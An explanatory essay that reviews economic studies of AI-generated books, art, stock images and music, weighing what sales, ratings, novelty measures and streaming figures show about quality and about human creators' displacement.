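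Seth Benzell, Fradkin's co-host on Justified Posteriors, suggested why AI might not change the top of the market. The quality of human books may have a heavy upper tail, while a language model tends towards the most likely next word and so rarely produces an outlier. Recent books support his idea less than earlier ones. No books with AI text reached the highest levels of use in 2023, but some had by 2025.

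### Who writes the AI books

Reimers and Waldfogel found that books with AI text had 61% fewer ratings than books without it, after controlling for category and month of release. Their star ratings were also 0.2 lower, a large gap given that nearly every book scores between 4 and 5. They ranked worse in sales too, so they don't have fewer ratings only because their readers are less likely to leave them.

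New authors and those with weaker sales use AI more. Among authors whose first book came out after 2022, more than 40% of releases contained AI text, compared with about 10% among authors who had published before. The share was lower still for those whose earlier books had sold well. To account for these differences between authors, Reimers and Waldfogel compared AI and non-AI books by the same author in the census.

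| Year of release | AI books compared with all other books | AI books compared with the same author's other books |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89% fewer ratings | 35% fewer |
| 2024 | 84% fewer | 30% fewer |
| 2025 | 78% fewer | 29% fewer |

Differences between authors explain most of the gap, though an author's AI books still do noticeably worse than the same author's other books.

Both gaps narrowed. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the narrowing of the same-author gap to better AI, but the evidence for that is weak. On their logarithmic scale, the same-author gap shrank by 0.10 between 2023 and 2025, less than the margin of error on either year's estimate, while the overall gap shrank by 0.69. Most of the overall narrowing therefore seems to come from better authors taking up AI, though some could come from the age correction, which is least certain for the newest books.

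Surveys find much wider use of AI than the one-tenth rate found in established authors' books. Reimers and Waldfogel cite an April 2025 survey in which 45% of 1,229 authors, most of them self-published, said they used AI to help with their work. Another 48% neither used it nor planned to, and more than three quarters of the non-users thought it unethical. In a November 2025 survey, 61% of writers and 42% of fiction authors said they used AI tools. An author who uses ChatGPT only for a plot or an advertisement would report using AI in a survey, but the book's preview would contain no AI text.

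A few people have used AI to publish books faster than anyone could write them unaided. The tenth most prolific author in the census each year released about 20 books until 2022, and over 100 in 2025. Thirty-six authors in the census first published in 2024 or 2025 and already had at least 50 titles. One of them had 456 titles with 37 ratings in total, and the other 35 authors had no ratings. Six Colors' *Unauthorized AI biographies are all over Amazon* describes a *New York Times* interview with a retired cybersecurity consultant who has published hundreds of AI books.

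The romance author with 21 pen names, who goes by Coral Hart, did better, reportedly selling about 50,000 copies across more than 200 novels, or roughly 250 copies of each. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' data, the author name that earned the most from novels with substantial AI text had only eight such titles, on which readers spent $1.7 million in a year. The best-selling novel of this kind sold 80,431 copies. Releasing hundreds of books has so far been a poor way to get a hit, which counts against the simplest version of the "shots on goal" argument.

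### What readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate of AI's value to readers has shrunk with each version of their paper. In January, they compared two hypothetical markets, one with only books produced under the conditions of 2020 to 2022 and the other with only books produced under those of 2023 to 2025. With equal numbers of books, readers in the second market would have been 13% worse off because the books were weaker. With the actual numbers, 3.6 million and 6.7 million, they were 21% better off. If releases tripled permanently, the gain would be 53%. The abstract's claim that AI could raise consumer surplus "by a quarter to a half" is based on these results.

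NBER's summary, published in May, repeats the 13% loss but puts the two gains at about 5% and 10%, without explaining the change. The revised paper, also from May, drops the comparison of eras. By then Reimers and Waldfogel had run Pangram on their sample, so they could calculate how much consumer surplus readers would lose if the books with AI text were removed from each year's releases.

| Year | AI books' share of releases | AI books' share of use (implied) | Gain in consumer surplus from AI books |
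|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23% | about 1% | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 34% | about 6% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 53% | about 12% | 7.2% |

The estimate changed mainly because the revision addressed a different question. The January estimate attributed every change after 2022 to AI, including any extra books that people wrote themselves, and its upper figure assumed that output would stay at its peak. The revision counts only books that contain AI text. According to the abstract of the newest version, which gives no figure, AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly" (Reimers and Waldfogel). The title also changed from "Quantity and Quality" to "Quantity and Usage", which more accurately describes what the paper measures.

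The share of use in the table comes from the model's formula. In the model, the gain depends on how much reading goes to AI books and how easily readers would have found another new book instead. In 2025, AI books made up more than half of releases but received about an eighth of the use. The 2025 gain falls to 3.2% if new books are closer substitutes for one another than Reimers and Waldfogel's main estimate assumes, and rises to 9.8% if they are poorer substitutes.

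The 7% gain is relative to the value of a single year's new e-books, so it is much smaller as a share of everything people could read, including older books. The estimate also assumes that people would have written the same books without AI, so it leaves out any loss from AI driving out human authors.

Timothy Taylor, who writes the economics blog Conversable Economist, finds a modest gain believable. He reads a lot of mysteries, many of middling quality, and suspects that AI could help improve some of them. He adds the condition that readers can easily ignore the bad books, which Reimers and Waldfogel assume in their model.

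### The sales of 14,419 novels

Chakrabarty and colleagues took a random sample of self-published genre novels, such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five largest American trade publishers gave them daily sales up to June 2026. They left out novels that hardly sold, obtained the full text of the other 14,419 and ran every chapter through Pangram. None of the novels carried a statement on whether it contained AI text. Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text but does not tell buyers.

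They sorted the novels into three groups and counted pre-orders and the first 90 days of sales.

| Text that Pangram flagged | Share of novels | Share of sales | Share of revenue | Share of the best-selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% ("light") | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than 25% ("substantial") | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

Novels with substantial AI text sold about half as well, on average, as novels without any. The gap was much wider in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, partly because it included the hundreds of thousands of AI books that nobody buys, and its human-written group included books from traditional publishers. Novels with more AI text also sold less. Those with more than half their text flagged as AI made up 15% of the sample but 7.9% of its sales.

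Books with substantial AI text grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% of sales in the second quarter of 2026. Among novels newly entering the top 25 of their genre, the proportion with substantial AI text rose from near zero to 31%.

This top 25 ranks only novels in the sample, so it is not the same as Amazon's own bestseller list. It excludes novels published before 2023, however well they still sell. Novels without AI text have lately held their places better. The share of these novels that stayed in the top 25 from one quarter to the next fell to about 28% at its lowest and ended near 62%.

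Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared genres and months by how many of their novels had substantial AI text. Novels without it held about 88% of the top places where few novels had such text, and about 63% where many did. The researchers present this as a sign that AI novels crowd out others. However, some decline would occur as the number of AI novels grows, even if no human author sold less.

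### Growth figures that start from an empty shelf

The study found that the number of novels grew faster than readers' spending on them. By early 2026, the number of novels released was 38.3 times its level in the first quarter of 2023. The number that sold at least one copy in a quarter was 19.2 times as high, and quarterly revenue was 8.9 times as high.

Most of this growth comes from the sample's start date. The sample contains no novels from before January 2023, so its total starts with one quarter's releases and grows every quarter. Even at a constant release rate, the total would be 13 times as large by the 13th quarter. The remaining factor of about three is real growth, because quarterly releases over the whole period averaged about three times the first quarter's number.

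The gap between novels and revenue would also appear in a market with no AI. Suppose authors release 1,000 novels every quarter, and each sells 100 copies in its first quarter, 20 in its second and five in every later one. By the thirteenth quarter, 13 times as many novels are selling, but sales are only 1.75 times as high. Sales per novel have dropped from 100 copies to about 13, even though each new novel sells as well as the first ones did. The gap between 19.2 and 8.9 is therefore weak evidence that novels are taking sales from one another.

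Comparing novels at the same age gives better evidence. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked at revenue in the first 90 days for novels released in 2023 and 2025, counting only those that sold at least one copy. Revenue fell in six of the eight genres. Among novels without AI text it fell in seven, so the arrival of many poorly selling AI novels cannot fully explain the fall. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where novels without AI text earned 35% more. AI text came to that group last and was least common there, which Chakrabarty and colleagues take as a sign that AI caused the fall elsewhere.

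That is one exception among eight genres, and fantasy may just have been in fashion. Revenue per novel rose in 2024, for novels with and without AI text, before falling below its 2023 level in 2025. The share of AI novels was already rising in 2024, so dilution alone does not explain this rise and fall. The group without AI text also changes over time. If successful authors start using a little AI, their novels move into the "light" group, which lowers average revenue in the group they left even if their sales stay the same.

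### Steady output and lower revenue per book

Reimers and Waldfogel found that, adjusted for career stage, releases by authors who had published before language models arrived were stable from 2020 to mid-2023 and have risen since 2024. In their newest abstract, they add that these authors' output of books without AI text has been stable.

This is compatible with the falling revenue that Chakrabarty and colleagues found. An author who still publishes two novels a year but earns $4,000 from each instead of $5,000 has lost a fifth of that income. Many self-published authors have other jobs or were already halfway through the next book, and some may respond to lower earnings by publishing more. If low earnings eventually make people stop writing, the effect would be delayed, as Godin predicted. So far there is evidence of income dilution in this market, but not of displacement.

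The two studies are harder to reconcile on how many readers each human-written book gets. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the average number of ratings for books without AI text stayed roughly constant, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue from novels without AI text fell. This may be because Reimers and Waldfogel include nonfiction and books from traditional publishers, and the decline may be limited to self-published genre fiction, where people read many similar books. Reimers and Waldfogel's correction for a book's age could also hide a recent drop in early sales.

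Part of the difference may come from Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's $12-a-month subscription, which lets subscribers read about half of the e-books in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample at no extra charge. Chakrabarty and colleagues cannot separate this borrowing from ordinary sales. They calculate revenue as copies times price, which may be far from what the author received for a novel that people mostly borrow. They found that novels without AI text had a smaller lead in genres where more of the novels were in the subscription. The data also don't measure authors' paychecks, since they leave out Amazon's commission and an author may use several names, though Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, covered the study for *Fortune* under a headline about human authors' paychecks.

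Lawyers care about falling revenue because of an argument called market dilution. In the United States, a company that copies books to train an AI model can claim fair use as a defense, and courts then consider whether the copying harms the market for those books. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a group of authors sued Meta for using their books in training. Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta but wrote that a flood of competing AI books could decide such cases if authors supplied evidence of it, which these authors had not. Chakrabarty and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, offer their study as that evidence. It covers self-published novels in general and does not identify books that anyone copied for training, so a court would still have to connect its findings to the copied books. The argument matters only indirectly for readers, because authors can lose income to AI books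 whether or not those books are good.

### What the detector may miss

Pangram rarely mislabels human-written books as AI-written in these data. Reimers and Waldfogel used it to test 9,923 books from 2020 to 2022, when almost nobody could have used a language model to write a book, and the share it flagged was close to zero.

AI text that Pangram mistakes for human writing is a larger problem. If Pangram missed one in ten of the AI books of 2025, the true number would be 1.80 million instead of 1.62 million, and the number of human-written books would be 1.27 million, almost exactly the total for 2022. If it missed one in four, human-written books would have fallen by 29% since 2022, a large displacement that the published figures would not show. Pangram catches nearly all ordinary AI prose, so a miss rate of one in four is unlikely. But it flagged only 3% of passages from the fine-tuned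 models in Chakrabarty and colleagues' earlier experiment, so the miss rate could rise quickly if authors learn to fine-tune.

AI books that Pangram misses would also make AI books look worse than they are, because the people who can disguise AI text are probably the more skilled users. Their books would count as human-written and raise that group's average. Books whose AI-written chapters come after the preview also count as human-written. Reimers and Waldfogel are reassured that the AI share Pangram found is close to the share expected if AI caused all the growth since 2022. This check assumes that the number of human-written books did not change, so it cannot show that the number held steady.

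### Popular books and good books

Neither study had anyone judge whether the books were good. Reimers and Waldfogel told the *New York Times* that, as economists, they are less concerned with literary quality than with the growth of the market, according to FlowingData. They write in their paper that whether AI helps produce books critics would admire is a separate question, and that the unchanged top ranks suggest a limit to how much AI can do for "elite cultural production". That goes a little further than the evidence, because the top ranks by ratings contain mostly popular books, and an admired novel with 300 readers would be far below them.

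Sales can be a misleading measure of how much buyers benefit. After the American activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, an AI-made biography that had been on sale since February became an Amazon best seller. It probably sold thousands of copies, according to *New York Times* reporting quoted in *Amazon Will Print Book-Length A.I. Gibberish on Demand*. Dozens of buyers left scathing reviews, one calling it "a scam", and Amazon withdrew it. Reimers and Waldfogel's model would count each of those purchases as a benefit to the buyer.

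Hachette, one of the largest publishers, cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found that AI had generated most of it. If the analysis was right, a publisher that rejects most of the books it considers had accepted one written largely by AI. This suggests that such books are not always obviously bad, but it is limited evidence of quality, because publishers buy novels they expect to sell and Hachette later reversed its decision.

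Chakrabarty and colleagues' comparison with prize-winning fiction comes closest to a measure of originality. They measured the percentage of each novel's words that belong to a "rare expression", a run of at least five words that appears in no more than five books in Google's index and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. One example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". A high percentage means that much of the novel's phrasing already exists in a few other books. The average was 41.6% for the 200 best-selling novels with substantial AI text, 37.2% for the 200 best-selling novels without AI text, and 19.1% for 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary awards.

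By this measure, the AI bestsellers are much closer to human-written genre bestsellers than either group is to prize fiction. AI novels that reused more rare phrasing also earned more, but there was no clear link among the human-written novels. Readers of genre fiction may like familiar phrasing, or successful AI novels may come from authors who steer the program towards the conventions of a popular genre. The measure cannot show that any author or program copied a particular book. A novel with little reuse is not necessarily excellent, since a clumsy writer can also produce sentences nobody has written before.

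## Images and music on online platforms

The book studies measured what people bought and how familiar the phrasing was, so they don't show whether the stories were new. Novelty is easier to study in pictures, because software can describe each picture in a sentence and researchers can compare the sentences. Art-sharing websites also show who posted each picture and when, so researchers can follow the same artists before and after they started using AI.

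### Novelty on an art-sharing website

In 2024 Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee found that AI users' most novel pictures became more novel over time while the average novelty of their pictures fell, according to Boston University's *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2025), a short summary of their paper. The printing-press argument predicts the same pattern for quality. But the increase among the most novel pictures could come from better ideas or just from posting more pictures.

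Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) separated these two explanations in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*. They followed 31,076 people who posted digital art on one large website between August 2021 and December 2023. Midjourney released its first image generator in February 2022, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model that anyone could download and retrain, followed that October. The researchers counted artists as AI users if they had tagged any work as AI-made or posted in the website's AI art groups. They matched these artists with others who had been about as productive and prominent before Midjourney's release but never disclosed using AI.

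To measure novelty, Zhou and colleagues used one program to write a short description of each picture's subject and another to turn the description into a list of numbers, so that similar subjects got similar numbers. They did the same for 21,384 fine-art paintings, so that nobody got credit for a subject that painters had already used. If each picture were a dot on a sheet of paper and a rubber band were stretched around all the dots, the dots touching the band would have the most unusual subjects. Zhou and colleagues call this band the "idea frontier", and they calculated it in five dimensions instead of two.

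Midjourney's release had no immediate effect on the size of the frontier. After Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out, AI users' frontier grew faster than non-users'. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an open model helped more because people could adapt it to niche subjects and share the results. The table compares the two groups' average number of frontier works over the period after Midjourney's release.

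| Works by AI users included | Frontier works, compared with non-users |
|---|---|
| Everything they posted | 2.2% more |
| A random sample as large as the non-users' output | 2.1% fewer |

The random sample left out about 48% of the AI users' works, so AI users were posting nearly twice as much as non-users. The extra volume accounts for the 4.3% difference between the two rows, which peaked at 6.6% by the end of 2023. The AI users' actual lead over non-users was only about half of the 4.3%, because their rate per picture had fallen. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that AI helped people find new subjects except by letting them make more pictures.

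Posting twice as much produced only 2% more frontier works, in large part because of geometry. If 1,000 dots are drawn at random from a two-dimensional bell curve, a rubber band stretched around them touches about 11.5 on average. With 2,000 dots it touches about 12.2, only 6% more, although the new dots are just as unusual as the old ones. In five dimensions the number rises faster, but it still does not double. The frontier moves outward as people add pictures, whereas the bar in the definition of excellent works is fixed. A count of works beyond a fixed level of unusualness would probably have shown a larger gain from volume. The second row of the table avoids this problem because both groups have the same number of works, and there the loss is small.

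The new subjects also came from more people over time. Before AI, the top tenth of the artists who later adopted it had made nearly 35% of their group's frontier works. That share rose after Midjourney's release, then fell to about 23% by the end of 2023, while among non-users it stayed above 30%. Artists who had explored few subjects before AI raised their output most and gained most from doing so, while those who had explored many kept posting about as much as before. This fits the optimists' claim that cheap tools bring in talent from outside the established group.

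Some artists counted as non-users probably used AI without saying so, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were. Zhou and colleagues estimate that if 30% of the non-users did this, the measured effects would be about half their true size. They call the results suggestive because artists who chose AI may have differed from the others in ways the matching did not account for.

### Why a novel subject is not a good picture

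The method discards almost everything that makes a picture good. A Vermeer of a woman reading by a window and a beginner's sketch of the same scene would get nearly the same description, and so nearly the same position on the map. Zhou and colleagues chose this method to study people's ideas rather than the visual style of whichever model drew the picture.

A picture can also reach the frontier by being absurd. A walrus dentist made of cheese may be a subject that no painter has used, and the picture may still be worthless. But many great works would fall inside the frontier because they combine familiar things. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Picasso's synthesis of Western and African art. In Simonton's terms, they measured only originality, and a highly original picture that fails as a picture has little creative value.

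According to Boston University's summary of the 2024 study, AI-assisted artists "may produce artworks that their peers evaluate more favorably". This is only a hint about merit, because peers' approval on a website is closer to popularity than to expert judgement. The website in the 2025 study also caters to hobbyists. The two studies support a narrower version of the optimists' case, in which more attempts produced somewhat more new subjects, though slightly fewer per attempt.

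### A stock-image market with and without AI

Stock images are ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists license, such as a photograph of a woman filling up her car. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied one of the largest marketplaces for them. In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would start accepting AI images, and it did so six months later. For copyright reasons it did not accept AI images that show real brands, which gave the researchers a control group that is not available for Amazon's books.

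The study treated 1,841 search keywords as separate markets and compared ordinary ones, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks and Chanel. These markets contained about 3.3 million images by 62,000 sellers.

Goldberg and Lam begin with a model of how AI images could help or harm such a market. Each seller decides whether to make an image, and whether to use AI. Each buyer decides whether to search, sees one image at random and buys it if it suits. A buyer searches when

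average chance that an image suits + β × number of images > cost of searching

where β is the value buyers place on a wider choice. Suppose that half of the human-made images would suit a buyer but only 30% of the AI ones. If the market goes from 1,000 human images to 800 human and 1,200 AI images, the average chance drops from 50% to 38%. More people will search only if the thousand extra images are worth more than 0.12 to them on the same scale. Otherwise buyers leave, and a market with twice as many images has fewer customers. The model shows how a flood can hurt buyers without the pollution penalty that Zhang and Zhang had to assume. It probably overstates the danger, because people on the real site search by keyword and see ranked results.

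The next table shows what happened in markets open to AI images, compared with the brand markets. The last column comes from *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), the abstract of a talk about a revised version of the study.

| Change where sellers could offer AI images | 2025 paper | 2026 abstract |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active sellers | +89% | +47% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
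| Sellers of images made without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Images sold | +48% | +82% |
| Images sold that were made without AI | −32% | −28% |
| Predicted quality of new images | +0.9% | +10% |
| Predicted quality of new images made without AI | +0.2% | +2% |

The 2025 paper's introduction gives smaller figures for growth, 78% more images and 39% more sales. Waikar (2025) repeats them in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, an article from Stanford's business school. These figures are coefficients on a logarithmic scale, where 0.786 means that the number of images was multiplied by about 2.2, a rise of 119%. The introduction also gives the quality gain as 2%, but the paper's estimates put it at 0.45 points on an average of 49.4, or 0.9%. Even the converted percentages are approximate, because Goldberg and Lam added one to every count before taking logarithms,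 and half of the ordinary markets had five or fewer sales a month.

The sales figure is less certain than the others. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold but not when, so they assumed every sale happened in the month of release. When they spread sales over later months, following the pattern in a smaller sample, the estimated rise in total sales shrank from 48% to 13%. The estimated fall in sales of non-AI images stayed at about a third.

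Quality here means predicted sales. Goldberg and Lam trained a program on images from before the rule change to predict, from an image's appearance and tags, whether it would sell. Given one image that sold and one that did not, the program gives the sold one the higher score about 72% of the time. The score therefore measures how closely a new image resembles the kind that used to sell, and generators imitate such images well. The 2026 abstract uses new measures and reports a gain about ten times as large, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

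The researchers' view of variety has changed more. The 2025 paper reports that AI images made the markets more varied, and Goldberg told Waikar that the images were not just copies of one another or of existing images. The 2026 abstract reports that AI images cluster heavily around similar characteristics, which may limit their value. It also reports that sellers who do not use AI have moved into niches.

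### Why average quality rose for stock images and fell for books

The contrast arises partly because the measures differ. Use per book on Amazon falls when readers spread their time over more books, but an image's predicted sales depend only on the image itself. The stock-image figure closest to use per book is the proportion of new images that sold, which also fell after AI images arrived, by about five percentage points. It had averaged 24% in the ordinary markets.

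Unlike Amazon, the marketplace has staff who review every submitted image for technical quality and originality, and reject images that are too similar to others. Its average therefore leaves out the rejected images, and nobody outside the company knows how many there were.

Sellers must label AI images, and the marketplace suspends sellers who lie and removes all their images. Buyers can see the labels and filter by them, which reduces the lemons problem. Buyers can also judge an image in a second, while a reader may need several chapters to find out that a novel is bad.

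Buyers pay for a subscription that covers a set number of images, so every image costs the same. A seller with low costs therefore cannot undercut a photographer, and a buyer who chooses an AI image presumably likes it at least as much as the alternatives. On Amazon, by contrast, authors can lower their prices, and a cheap mediocre book may sell well. The drawback of uniform prices is that they cannot fall to discourage sellers from adding more images than buyers want.

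Finally, weak sellers left. Predicted quality began to rise in the six months after the announcement, before the new policy took effect, while the number of active sellers fell by 14%. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," Goldberg told Waikar, adding that this is what people traditionally hope competition will do. On Amazon, authors who published before language models arrived have so far kept releasing books.

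Sales among the stock marketplace's remaining non-AI sellers became much more concentrated, which Goldberg and Lam take as a sign that some of those who left had held a sizable share of the market. The drop in non-AI sellers also includes people who switched to AI.

A rising average also does not show what will happen later. A seller whose photographs score poorly this year may be a beginner who would have become excellent in ten years had they continued. Godin predicts this delayed loss. The program that scores images cannot measure work that is never made. Goldberg and Lam also warn that a steep decline in human images could eventually hurt the AI generators, because developers train new models on those images.

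Output of images made without AI fell by about 23% in markets for pictures without people and by 17% in markets for pictures of people. Sellers need a signed release for an image that shows a person's likeness, and a release is harder to get for a generated face, so the rule seems to have protected some photographers. Output without AI also fell less in small markets (13%) than in large ones (25%).

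Buyers' accounts are less favourable than the predicted quality. Adobe Stock had about 313 million AI images by spring 2025, against 342 million photographs, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). Sellers had uploaded nearly as many AI images in three years as other works in twenty. PetaPixel's *Designers Complain AI is Making Stock Photo Websites ‘Unusable’* (2025) quotes a designer who kept getting AI images after choosing to exclude them, and noticed their "unfinished, uncanny edges" only while editing. Another said filtering took twice as long as before. These are a few complaints from people annoyed enough to post them, but they describe lost time, which sales figures don't measure, and a kind of fault that a program trained on images from before AI may not detect.

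### Illustrators who post less

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, tested for displacement by following individual artists on Pixiv, a Japanese website for anime- and manga-style art. They collected every post from the site. In October 2022, Anlatan released the NovelAI image generator, which drew in this style unusually well. By November, AI images made up about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics, because the generator could not keep a character's hair and clothes the same from panel to panel. Kim and colleagues therefore used comic artists as the control group.

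Fewer than 0.5% of the artists already on Pixiv switched to posting mostly AI images. Newcomers posted nearly all of the AI work, each uploading about 15 pictures a month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator. Illustrators who did not take up AI cut their uploads by about 10% compared with comic artists. The cut was about 14% among those who used Pixiv to sell their work, and it was also disproportionately large among the 1% who had posted most.

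Two findings suggest that competition from AI caused the decline in uploads. Illustrations received fewer bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures they like, and artists need that attention to sell subscriptions. Uploads also fell most among artists who drew characters from the series that AI users depicted most often, such as a popular game or cartoon. The illustrators most exposed to AI started drawing characters from more series.

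In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) found a larger drop on the art website DeviantArt. In November 2022 the site added its own image generator and by default made members' art available for training it. Digital artists who did not use AI then published 21% fewer works, compared with artists who make physical crafts. Kim and colleagues argue that studies of popular and productive artists overstate the typical effect. DeviantArt's artists may also have posted less to keep their pictures out of the training data. Neither study can show whether artists made less art or merely posted it elsewhere.

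A loss of this size could cancel the gain from the added AI images. Suppose human illustrators made 1,000 works a month, ten of them excellent, and now make 890, about nine of them excellent. If AI images are 22% of the total, there are about 250 of them. To make up for the lost excellent work, about one AI image in 230 must be excellent, compared with one in 100 human works. If quality follows a bell curve with the same spread for both, AI images can be at most about 0.3 standard deviations worse on average. If they are a full standard deviation worse, the number of excellent works falls by about a tenth.

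That example assumes the missing works are as good as the rest, which nobody has measured. Popularity gives only a rough idea of the gap in quality between AI illustrations and others. In their first three months on Pixiv, AI illustrations got about 63 bookmarks a month each, compared with about 75 for other illustrations. The data end in March 2023, so they cover the first six months of one early generator. Better tools have since come out. They could make AI images good enough to offset the loss, but they could also drive away more illustrators.

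### AI songs on Deezer

Deezer has published the most detailed figures for music. Its detector recognises fully AI-generated tracks from the most widely used generators, including Suno and Udio. These tracks made up about 10% of daily uploads in January 2025 and 18% that April, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The share was about 44% a year later, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), and in June 2026 it passed half on the busiest days.

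People hardly listen to AI-generated tracks. They account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, Wendel reports for the company. If 85% were fraudulent, genuine listening would be 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. On Apple Music, about a third of new uploads are AI-generated, but they get less than 0.5% of listening, according to *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026).

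The fraud exploits the way streaming services pay. As Michigan Public explains, Spotify, Apple Music and several others divide royalties pro rata, so a musician whose songs get 1% of the streams gets about 1% of the money. A fraudster can generate thousands of tracks with AI almost for free, upload them and have bots play them. The tracks don't have to be good, only different enough from others to pass as separate tracks. Deezer believes that fraud is the main reason people upload fully AI-generated music. If so, most of the 90,000 tracks a day are not attempts to write a good song and should not be counted as "shots on goal".

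Deezer excludes manipulated streams when it calculates royalties. The remaining AI streams make up less than half a percent of the total, so AI music has diluted streaming income on Deezer only slightly so far. A study by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy forecasts that nearly 25% of music creators' revenues will be at risk by 2028. However, CISAC represents the creators who would lose the money.

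### Why low listening is a poor measure of quality

Since 2025 Deezer has kept AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, a rule that covered more than 42 million tracks by August 2026. Listeners find AI music on Deezer only by searching for it, following a link or importing it from another service. Even an excellent song would get few plays under this rule, whether a person or AI made it. Deezer's figures therefore show how much people listen to AI music when the platform does not promote it.

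Comparing half of uploads with 1% to 3% of streams is also unfair to new tracks of any kind, because the uploads are new music while the streams include older music. If music less than a year old gets a quarter of all streams, for example, then 0.3% of all streams would be 1.2% of the listening to new music. That is four times as large, though still tiny beside half of uploads. A better comparison would be between AI tracks and human tracks that came out in the same month and that Deezer also did not recommend.

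In July 2026 Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) announced that the company would remove AI tracks used for fraud and any AI tracks that nobody had streamed for at least six months. The average AI track on the service will then have more listeners than before, even if AI music has not improved, so later figures will be harder to interpret.

### What listeners have, and what they say

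Other platforms may expose people to more AI music. Wendel reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the Ipsos survey for Deezer, 74% of music-streaming users thought they had none. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of people would have AI music in their playlists without knowing it.

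"At least one" is a low threshold, though. If one in 600 songs people save is AI-generated, someone with 500 saved songs has about a 57% chance of having at least one. The figure is therefore compatible with listeners giving AI music very little attention. Detection errors could also inflate the figure, especially for long playlists. If Deezer's tool wrongly flagged one human track in a thousand, 39% of people with 500 human songs would appear to have saved an AI one. People who move to Deezer, which advertises its measures against AI music, may also not be typical listeners.

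The survey, published in November 2026, is a good source on what people want from platforms. Four in five want labels on AI music, including music that people made with AI's help, and 60% think fully AI-generated songs should not share the main charts with human-made ones. Opinion also depends on how AI is used. While 45% would accept a favourite artist using it to produce, mix or master a track, 54% would not accept a full track made with little human involvement.

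Ipsos had asked many of the same questions a year earlier. Between the two surveys, the share of people in the United States who see AI as a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 percentage points to 37%. The share was 61% in Brazil and 35% across all eight countries surveyed.

None of these answers measures how good the music is. The 69% who think AI threatens musicians' livelihoods may be right even if the songs are excellent. A third of respondents said they had never listened to fully AI-generated music, so their opinions rest on its reputation, though the playlist data suggest that many of them have heard it without knowing. Deezer chose the questions and has an interest in the results, since it licenses its detector to other companies and markets itself as a protector of human artists, but that does not make the answers false.

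The company's earlier survey, in November 2025, included a blind test with two AI songs and one human song, and 97% of people could not tell which was which. If they had labelled each song by tossing a coin, about 12% would have got all three right. The 3% success rate suggests that people shared a wrong idea of what AI music sounds like, perhaps because they expected it to be worse. The test used only three songs, and people who can't identify a song's origin don't necessarily like it.

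### Platforms as gatekeepers

Spotify has gone further than Deezer in deleting tracks but has published less about listening. In October 2026 it said it had kept more than 50 million "AI slop" and spam tracks out of recommendations over the previous year and had removed more than 75 million spam tracks altogether (McNeal, 2026, *Spotify's war on AI slop*). *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as 'AI-Generated Slop or Spam'* (Paul, 2026, Rolling Stone UK) reports the same numbers. Both figures mix AI music with other spam, so they do not give the number of AI songs, and they do not show whether Spotify deleted anything good.

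Online platforms have become gatekeepers, although cheap digital distribution was supposed to weaken gatekeeping. The stock marketplace rejects individual images that look poor or repetitive, and accepts AI images that pass the same check. Deezer instead applies its recommendation rule to every fully AI-generated track, whatever it sounds like. If Aguiar and Waldfogel are right about digital music, such a rule also shuts out rare hits, but little is lost if the tracks come from people who never meant anyone to listen.

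Deezer's six-month limit poses a similar risk to slow starters. Crawford's newsletter took years to find its readers, and a song by an unknown musician using AI could easily go six months without a play if the service does not recommend it. But without such limits, human newcomers would compete for recommendations with tens of thousands of extra tracks a day.

Streaming services are well placed to find out which risk is greater. A service could take a random sample of new AI tracks and human tracks by unknown artists, remove any with signs of fraud, and play each one to a few hundred volunteers without saying whether it was made by AI. How often listeners save or replay each track would show how many AI tracks are as popular as the best human ones. Expert judges could then rate the top songs from both groups.
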